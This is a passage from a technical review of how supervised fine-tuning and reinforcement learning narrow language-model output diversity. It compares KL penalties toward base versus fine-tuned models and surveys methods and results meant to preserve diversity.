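| Shenfeld and colleagues, digits | Pretrained only | New task | R² = 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | New task | Correlation of 0.52 |
| *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* | Instruction-tuned | Training documents | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.54 |
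| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Old tasks | Larger KL, less forgetting |
| Gan and colleagues | Pretrained for KL, instruction-tuned for forgetting | Training problems | No correlation computed |

Some papers use "base" for a model that has already been fine-tuned, which makes it easy to misread what the KL was measured from. Rojas Nunez and colleagues call Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, "the pretrained base model". In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL from the "base" grew, but that base had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

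The difference matters because moving further from an instruction-tuned model can mean moving closer to its base model. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, for example, Qwen3-8B's base model scored 56.5 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and its post-trained version scored 47.4. Further fine-tuning on unrelated news stories raised the post-trained version's score to 53.9. Across tasks, fine-tuning also tended to remove whatever post-training had added. The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 for the four models studied. Random error in the post-trained model's scores inflates these correlations, because both changes are calculated from those scores, but many of the changes were too large to be random error.

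The paper concludes that fine-tuning pulls a model's behavior back toward that of its pretrained base model. It didn't measure KL from the base model, so it is unknown whether the output distribution also moved back. If it did, KL from the base model would fall while forgetting occurred and KL from the starting model grew.

### A sense of scale

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides reference values for many public models. It compares the probabilities the models assign to the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text.

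| Pair of models | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and data, different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

For comparison, the estimated entropy of the texts is about 0.71 bits per byte. Fine-tuning usually changed a model less than switching to another model of the same type would, but the mean for fine-tuning was 1.5, so some fine-tuned models had moved much further. The 66 pairs are parents and children in public model lineages, and some parents were themselves fine-tuned, so the "before" model is again not always a base model.

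These values can't be compared with KL on a policy's own responses. At 0.40 bits per byte, an average text of 972 bytes would have a KL of about 270 nats, far above the 6 or 10 nats of best-of-n sampling. Part of this gap comes from the estimator, which takes half the variance, across texts, of the difference in log-probability between two models, so a standard deviation of only 23 nats gives about 270. The estimate is close to the true KL when the two models are similar, but it may be far off when they differ more.

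The choice of texts matters too, because a chat model might give one answer to every request for a story while still assigning reasonable probabilities to news articles and code from the Pile. The scale also reveals little about the kind of change. Quantization to 8 bits, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, isn't meant to change behavior, yet its median was slightly above that for fine-tuning.

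### Whether the same number predicts diversity

Forgetting and loss of diversity can occur separately. For example, a model that once gave five correct answers equally often might now always give the same one. It could still score perfectly on a benchmark, so its score would show no forgetting.

But in ParityMNIST, the two may have been closely related. The pretraining labels were random digits of the right parity, so an ideal starting network would give each of the five correct labels a probability of 20%. The reverse KL from that network would be 1.61 nats after SFT toward a single label and 0.92 nats after SFT toward two. SFT toward the ideal labels would keep all five and have a KL of zero. KL to the base would measure exactly how much label diversity was lost, as with the uniform base model in the frog example. However, Shenfeld and colleagues didn't report label diversity, and language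 models don't start out uniform.

None of the studies reviewed here reports a correlation between KL to a pretrained base model and a diversity score for the same language models, though three come close.

Khan and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO and with TMS, their method of training on answers from a model's earlier checkpoints. SFT sharply reduced the entropy of final answers to math problems, to 0.85, compared with 1.35 after GRPO and 1.28 after TMS. If SFT also moved the model furthest from its starting point, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, greater divergence would go with lower diversity. But Khan and colleagues use divergence to explain forgetting, not answer entropy, and three trained models would be too few to establish a correlation.

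Gan and colleagues report both KL from a pretrained model and pass@k as a measure of diversity, but their pass@k scores are probably average accuracy over many samples, which doesn't measure diversity. The untrained model's reported pass@128 on one benchmark was 24.2%, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy of 24.6%, and all four average scores fell slightly when the number of attempts doubled to 256. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so more attempts can't lower it. GRPO and GFT had similarly low KL but average reported pass@128 scores of 49.9% and 62.2%. If those scores are average accuracy, the gap doesn't show that KL fails to predict diversity.

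*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) provides the most direct causal evidence. In a path-finding task, output diversity kept falling during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A penalty toward the starting model preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. It also kept the probability of valid steps low if the starting model rarely took them, as the formula for the best policy predicts. In Kirk and colleagues' summarization runs, however, diversity was lower at higher penalties, so the planning result doesn't generalize to every task and training method.

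A single conversion from KL to diversity also may not work for all models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that the same change in average entropy per token corresponded to about three times as much change in the diversity of meaning among responses in fine-tuned models as in base models.

The link between KL to the base and retained diversity in language models is an inference from the mathematics and from research on forgetting. A direct test could follow Shenfeld and colleagues' design. Researchers would produce several SFT checkpoints from one pretrained model, tune each with many settings, and measure KL to the base, KL to the checkpoint, and the diversity of good answers on the same prompts. They could then see whether KL to the base predicts retained diversity better than KL to the checkpoint does.

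## Training that skips, widens or pulls back from the fine-tuned checkpoint

If the fine-tuned checkpoint is what limits a policy's diversity, then skipping the checkpoint, broadening it, or pulling the policy back toward the base model should make the policy more diverse at the same quality. Researchers have tried all three, but few measured both diversity and quality after the last stage of training.

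### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The Olmo 3 family includes six RL-Zero models, which went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT, DPO or a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues compared them with the family's Think and Instruct models. The best-known model to go from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| | Share of the base's diversity kept | GSM8K accuracy, one attempt | Stories preferred to the base's |
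|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 56% | – |
| RL-Zero | 93% on average | 50–61% | about 50% |
| Think | 38% | 93% | over 97% |
| Instruct | 34% | 80% | over 97% |

The model rewarded for working code retained 88% of its diversity, and the one rewarded for following checkable instructions retained 99%. The second figure would be about 93% without one task, predicting what code does, where that model's answers became twice as diverse as the base model's.

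On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, embedding distance fell by about half in three of the six models, from 0.319 in the base model to between 0.155 and 0.178. The final Think model scored 0.146, so skipping SFT gave little protection here. The loss may be less serious than it looks, because the base model's Vendi score was only 2.2, and the two SFT checkpoints still scored 2.0 and 2.1.

The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of their diversity because they changed so little, since a model that learns nothing would keep 100%. Their GSM8K accuracy was close to the base model's. Their stories were no better than the base model's, as expected, because nothing in their training rewarded good stories.

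Two further results are relevant to this objection. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on math and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. This comparison holds accuracy fixed, but Think was answering in a format it wasn't trained on.

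The other result comes from two RL-Zero models, one for code and one for math, that trained for more steps. On the eight tasks outside math, code and TruthfulQA, the longer-trained code model kept 94% of the base model's diversity, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. Both the longer-trained and the ordinary math models kept 94%. Longer training therefore didn't reduce diversity in either pair. But Karouzos and colleagues don't report any of these models' divergence from the base, so the longer runs may not have moved further from it.

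The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy a base model's diversity, but not that a model can keep that diversity while becoming as useful as Think or Instruct.

### A penalty toward the base that did not prevent the loss

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) also ran reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but with a KL penalty toward that model. They rewarded correct answers to math problems and counted how many different final answers the model gave to each training question over the whole run. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from the original base model.

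At first, the model in training solved new questions faster than the base model. Later it fell behind, and by the end it had solved fewer questions in total than the base model had with the same number of samples. It had also given fewer distinct answers, even to questions it never solved.

The loss of diversity on unsolved questions is surprising because GRPO doesn't train on them directly. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, all the answers get the same reward, so the reward doesn't make any of them more or less likely. Only the KL penalty acts on such a question, and it pulls the model toward the base model. The narrowing must therefore have spread from questions the model had solved, which Song and colleagues call a transfer of diversity degradation.

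They note that their version of the penalty, which uses the k3 estimator as a loss, in effect minimizes the forward KL from the base model. The penalty therefore had a suitable reference and direction, but diversity still fell. A larger coefficient might have preserved more of it.

Song and colleagues changed the reward in two ways, and both improved pass@k over ordinary GRPO in nearly all their comparisons. One version gave a bonus for answers that the model had rarely produced before, and the other penalized repeated answers within a batch. The bonus alone increased exploration during training but didn't consistently improve test results, so they also had to penalize answers that were already common.

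### SFT that takes less probability from the alternatives

Ordinary SFT minimizes cross-entropy, which raises the probability of each token in the demonstration and lowers that of every other token. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the example "I like coffee". Training on it also lowers the probability of "tea", which is a good continuation too, and this stops only when "coffee" has all the probability. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem with small datasets, where the model sees few of the plausible responses.

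GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) takes probability mainly from the tokens that are currently most likely, which protects the less likely ones. Its simplest form stops as soon as the demonstrated token is the most likely. The tested version uses a softer rule, and its ideal result is the distribution of the demonstrations raised to the power 0.7 and rescaled.

If one frog plot were 13 times as common in the demonstrations as each of the other seven, and a single token determined the plot, GEM's ideal checkpoint would produce it 6 times as often as each of the others. The effective number of plots would be 5.7, up from 3.8 in the demonstrations. The base model doesn't appear in this formula, so GEM's target is a flatter version of the demonstrations, not the base model's spread. In practice, GEM also stayed closer to the base model, moving the weights less than ordinary SFT did.

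Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from GPT-4 and other chat models. The resulting model's entropy was 0.42 with ordinary SFT and 0.76 with GEM. Single-sample quality hardly differed. Ordinary SFT scored 24.5 on chat and 32.7 on code, while GEM scored 24.9 and 32.6. With 100 attempts per programming problem, ordinary SFT solved 75.5% and GEM 82.5%. GEM therefore added diversity without visibly lowering single-sample quality, but Li and colleagues left reinforcement learning after fine-tuning to future work.

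Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) did test what happens next, in *SED-SFT*. They argue that GEM encourages diversity everywhere, including at tokens where only one choice makes sense. SED-SFT adds a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. It applies the penalty only where the model's top two or three tokens together have a fairly low probability, a sign that there are real alternatives. In their best setting, the penalty applied to 30% of positions.

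At the weight used in the paper, the total loss keeps falling as p rises to 1, so the penalty only slows the model's approach to certainty, and enough training would still make the model certain. At p = 0.9, the push toward the demonstrated token is 28% of what it would be under cross-entropy.

Chen, Liu and Meng fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on math with each method, then trained all the fine-tuned models with GRPO. DFT weights each token by the model's confidence in it. In the next table, Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's responses are to one another, so a lower score means more diversity. The other columns give average accuracy on eight math benchmarks.

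| SFT method | Self-BLEU after SFT (Llama) | Llama-3.2-3B: after SFT | After RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 57.2 |

DFT produced the least diverse checkpoint, which had the best accuracy after SFT and the worst after reinforcement learning. This agrees with the earlier experiments on over-trained checkpoints. GEM doesn't fit the pattern, because its checkpoint was more diverse than cross-entropy's but led to lower final accuracy. A diverse checkpoint can help later training, but the effect evidently depends on where the model is diverse.

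SED-SFT's advantage also depends heavily on the share of positions without the penalty. For the Llama model, SED-SFT beat cross-entropy by 2.06 points when that share was 70%, but by less than 0.1 points at 50% and 80%, and it did worse than cross-entropy at 20%. These comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main result, so choosing the best setting probably inflated that result. Chen, Liu and Meng also didn't report diversity after reinforcement learning, so the extra diversity may have helped that training and then disappeared.

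### Separating what to say from how to say it

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that SFT teaches a model how to respond well, which developers want, but also which topics, characters and settings to choose. Those choices may be an accident of the demonstrations.

Their method makes the second part explicit. During pretraining, short tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" precede each passage, so the model learns to produce a wide range of tags. In SFT, each response also comes with tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good response for given tags without learning which tags were most common in the demonstrations. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

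In terms of KL divergence, the method treats two parts of the KL to the base differently:

KL(π || b) = KL of the tags + average, over π's tags, of the KL of the response given its tags.

The method is meant to keep the first term small while leaving the second unrestricted. An ordinary KL penalty applies to the sum of the two, so it can't restrict the first without also restricting the second.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes and fine-tuned them on the Tülu 3 SFT data. They then prompted the models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used another model to label eight features of each story, such as its location and genre. They averaged the entropy of the labels.

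| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base model, pretraining with tags | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

For the largest model, ordinary SFT lowered the entropy by 1.68, which cuts the effective number of labels by at least two thirds, whether entropy is measured in bits or nats. The tags prevented about 85% of that drop, and 73% and 56% of the drop in the two smaller models. Average scores on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks differed by less than 1.5 points at every size.

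The drawback is that developers have to add the tags during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to an ordinary 1B base model, entropy reached only 7.06. The tags also have to be present during generation. Without them, the 2.5B model's score fell to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT.

They also varied the fine-tuning data, using sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the topic diversity of the model's stories followed that of the data, but with tags it depended much less on the data. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Olmo 3 lineages that narrow SFT data causes narrow output, because in that comparison the starting model changed along with the data.

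The experiments stop at SFT. In later preference tuning, the model would write tags as part of its output, and a reward could favor some of them. Developers might have to exclude the tags from that training too.

### SFT with a term for the base model

Adding a KL penalty to SFT itself limits the shift from the base more directly. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the usual form, the SFT loss plus β KL(π || ref). If the reference is the pretrained model, this penalizes the shift during SFT, which KL to the fine-tuned checkpoint does not measure.

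Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT objectives with a similar effect. They show that ordinary SFT follows from a problem that includes a KL term toward the base model, but the term drops out of the gradient and so doesn't keep the policy near the base model. With other divergences, the corresponding term stays in the gradient. In one version, based on the Pearson χ² divergence, the objective peaks when the log-ratio between the policy and the base model, plus a correction, reaches 2. Beyond that point, making the demonstration more likely no longer improves the objective.

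They fine-tuned two pretrained models and then ran DPO. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| SFT objective | Llama-3-8B: after SFT | After DPO | Mistral-7B: after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson χ² | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

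The two new objectives gave weaker checkpoints but slightly better models after DPO. But on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Llama model that used the squared Hellinger version scored 19.9 after DPO, compared with 21.1 for ordinary SFT. For Mistral, lowering the learning rate helped much more than changing the objective. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the checkpoint staying closer to the base, but they measured only quality, so the gains could have come without any extra diversity.

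### Whether a wider checkpoint stays wider

The formula for the best policy predicts that extra breadth will survive tuning. If every plot gets the same reward, a checkpoint that favors one by 6 to 1 should produce a tuned policy with the same ratio. In practice, training often narrows a policy more than the formula predicts.

In a discouraging example from the Olmo 3 models, the Instruct checkpoint was much more diverse than the Think checkpoint, yet Instruct ended slightly less diverse than Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that the SFT data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. They suspect that only changing the training method would raise that level.

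Two lineages are weak evidence for a general rule, especially because Instruct's SFT started from Think's checkpoint and its DPO data included extra preference pairs. Still, they suggest that a diversity-preserving SFT method shouldn't be judged by its checkpoint alone. The published experiments on the four SFT methods don't report diversity scores for the same model both before and after preference tuning. There is evidence that SED-SFT and Wang and colleagues' objectives improve final quality, but that is a separate benefit from preserving diversity.

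### Rehearsing the initial policy's correct answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty instead of the checkpoint. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the initial policy answer every training question eight times. Questions it gets right at least six or seven times, depending on the model, go into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest go into an exploration set.

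On the exploration set, the policy trains on reward alone, with no penalty. On the near-perfect set, it trains only to stay close to the initial policy, using a forward KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The forward KL needs only stored samples from the initial policy, and minimizing it amounts to SFT on the model's own old answers. DPH-RL keeps only the correct answers, so this step doesn't train the policy to repeat mistakes.

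In the first group of experiments, the initial policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Li, Zhou and colleagues call the "base model" even though it had already been instruction-tuned. They trained it to write database queries for the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on another set of database questions (Spider), and on math.

| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, average pass@k |
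|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, all the trained models did better than the initial policy with one attempt and worse with 16. Forward KL preserved no more than reverse KL on Bird, but it had an advantage on Spider and math, which the training didn't cover. The paper's claim that reverse KL accelerates the loss of diversity holds for math but not for Bird, where the reverse-KL run had a higher pass@16 than the run without a penalty.

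The comparison also changes more than the direction of the KL. DPH-RL applies its penalty only to questions the model has mastered and stores only correct answers, and either of these could account for part of the gain.

In another test, Li, Zhou and colleagues put all the training questions in both sets, so every question was anchored. This preserved the most breadth, with Pass@16 on Bird rising to 76.6, above the initial policy's. It also limited learning the most, with accuracy on one attempt falling to 57.4, below plain GRPO's.

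The second group of experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, so the penalty did measure divergence from a base model. The average pass@k on seven math benchmarks was 65.4 for the base model, 67.7 after GRPO, 68.0 with a reverse KL, 70.4 with DPH-RL's forward KL and 70.7 with its Jensen–Shannon version. Of the 30 hard problems in AIME 2025, the base model solved 17 within 64 attempts, the reverse-KL model 12 and the Jensen–Shannon model 16. With so few problems, chance could explain much of the difference between the last two, but the Jensen–Shannon model also had the higher average across the seven benchmarks.

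### Mixing weights or predictions

After SFT, developers can also move back toward the base model by averaging its weights with the fine-tuned model's, which helped Liu and colleagues' over-trained math checkpoint. The averaged model's outputs aren't a simple mixture of the two models' outputs, so developers can't calculate in advance how much diversity will return.

Mixing the two models' predictions at each token is easier to analyze and needs no training, but it requires running both models. Sampling from an ordinary average of the predictions is equivalent to picking one of the models at random for each token and sampling from it. The alternative is a geometric mixture, which is the form that results from penalizing both divergences.

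The choice between an average and a geometric mixture matters most for responses that SFT nearly eliminated. In the first frog example, SFT cut six of the eight plots from 12.5% to 0.1% each. If one token determines the plot, an equal average of the base and fine-tuned models gives each of those six plots 6.3%, while an equal geometric mixture gives each 2.0%. But the average also gives half the weight to everything else the base model does. If the base model tells a story only once in 100 attempts, an equal average over whole responses would fail to tell one about half the time.

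Springer and colleagues describe using base and aligned models together during generation as a trade-off between diversity and following instructions. Mixing the models may also restore less diversity than the mixing weights would lead one to expect. In Yang and colleagues' nudging experiment, a few words from a tuned model were enough to make the base model's text predictable.

Karouzos and colleagues write in their abstract that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their experiment only suppressed the tuned model's reasoning, so it doesn't test decoding with the base model. Running the base model alongside the tuned one supplies probabilities that the tuned weights no longer contain.

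### The case for and against a base anchor

The argument for measuring the preference-tuning penalty from the base model is that the best policy would then have the base model's relative probabilities among equally good answers, instead of the checkpoint's.

The main argument against using the base model as the reference is that the policy also inherits the base model's faults. A reward model misses many faults, and the best policy commits each missed fault as often as the reference does. Suppose the base model gives a false date in 20% of its answers, SFT has reduced this to 5%, and the reward model scores true and false dates the same. The best policy then gives false dates 5% of the time if the reference is the fine-tuned checkpoint, and 20% of the time if it is the base model. Toxic remarks and half-followed instructions would come back in the same way wherever the reward model missed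 them.

When the reward does penalize a fault, correcting it requires a larger difference in reward. If the base model answers one prompt in 100 and the policy should answer 99 in 100, the reward for answering must exceed the reward for not answering by 9.2β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.92, nearly the whole range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. A checkpoint that already answers every prompt doesn't need this difference.

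Olmo 3's base model scored −2.0 on WildBench's real user requests, far below the final Instruct model's 6.1. A penalty strong enough to preserve most of the base model's distribution would also preserve much of the behavior that led to its low score.

Anchoring to part of the base model avoids some of these problems. DPH-RL anchors only to correct answers, and the tags anchor only the choice of subject. Both methods require someone to decide which parts of the base model's behavior are worth keeping. This is easy for math, because a program can check the answer. A frog story requires a judge of quality or a list of the features that should vary, and a judge with narrow tastes would make the stories less varied again.

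Song and colleagues' runs from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and the DPH-RL runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B used a pretrained model as the reference in the KL penalty. But reinforcement learning also started from that model, so KL to the base and KL to the starting checkpoint were the same quantity. These runs therefore can't show what happens when SFT has already narrowed the policy and the penalty pulls it back past the checkpoint toward the base model. The closest example in a full preference-tuning pipeline is still InstructGPT's pretraining term, which did not anchor the policy's answers to prompts.
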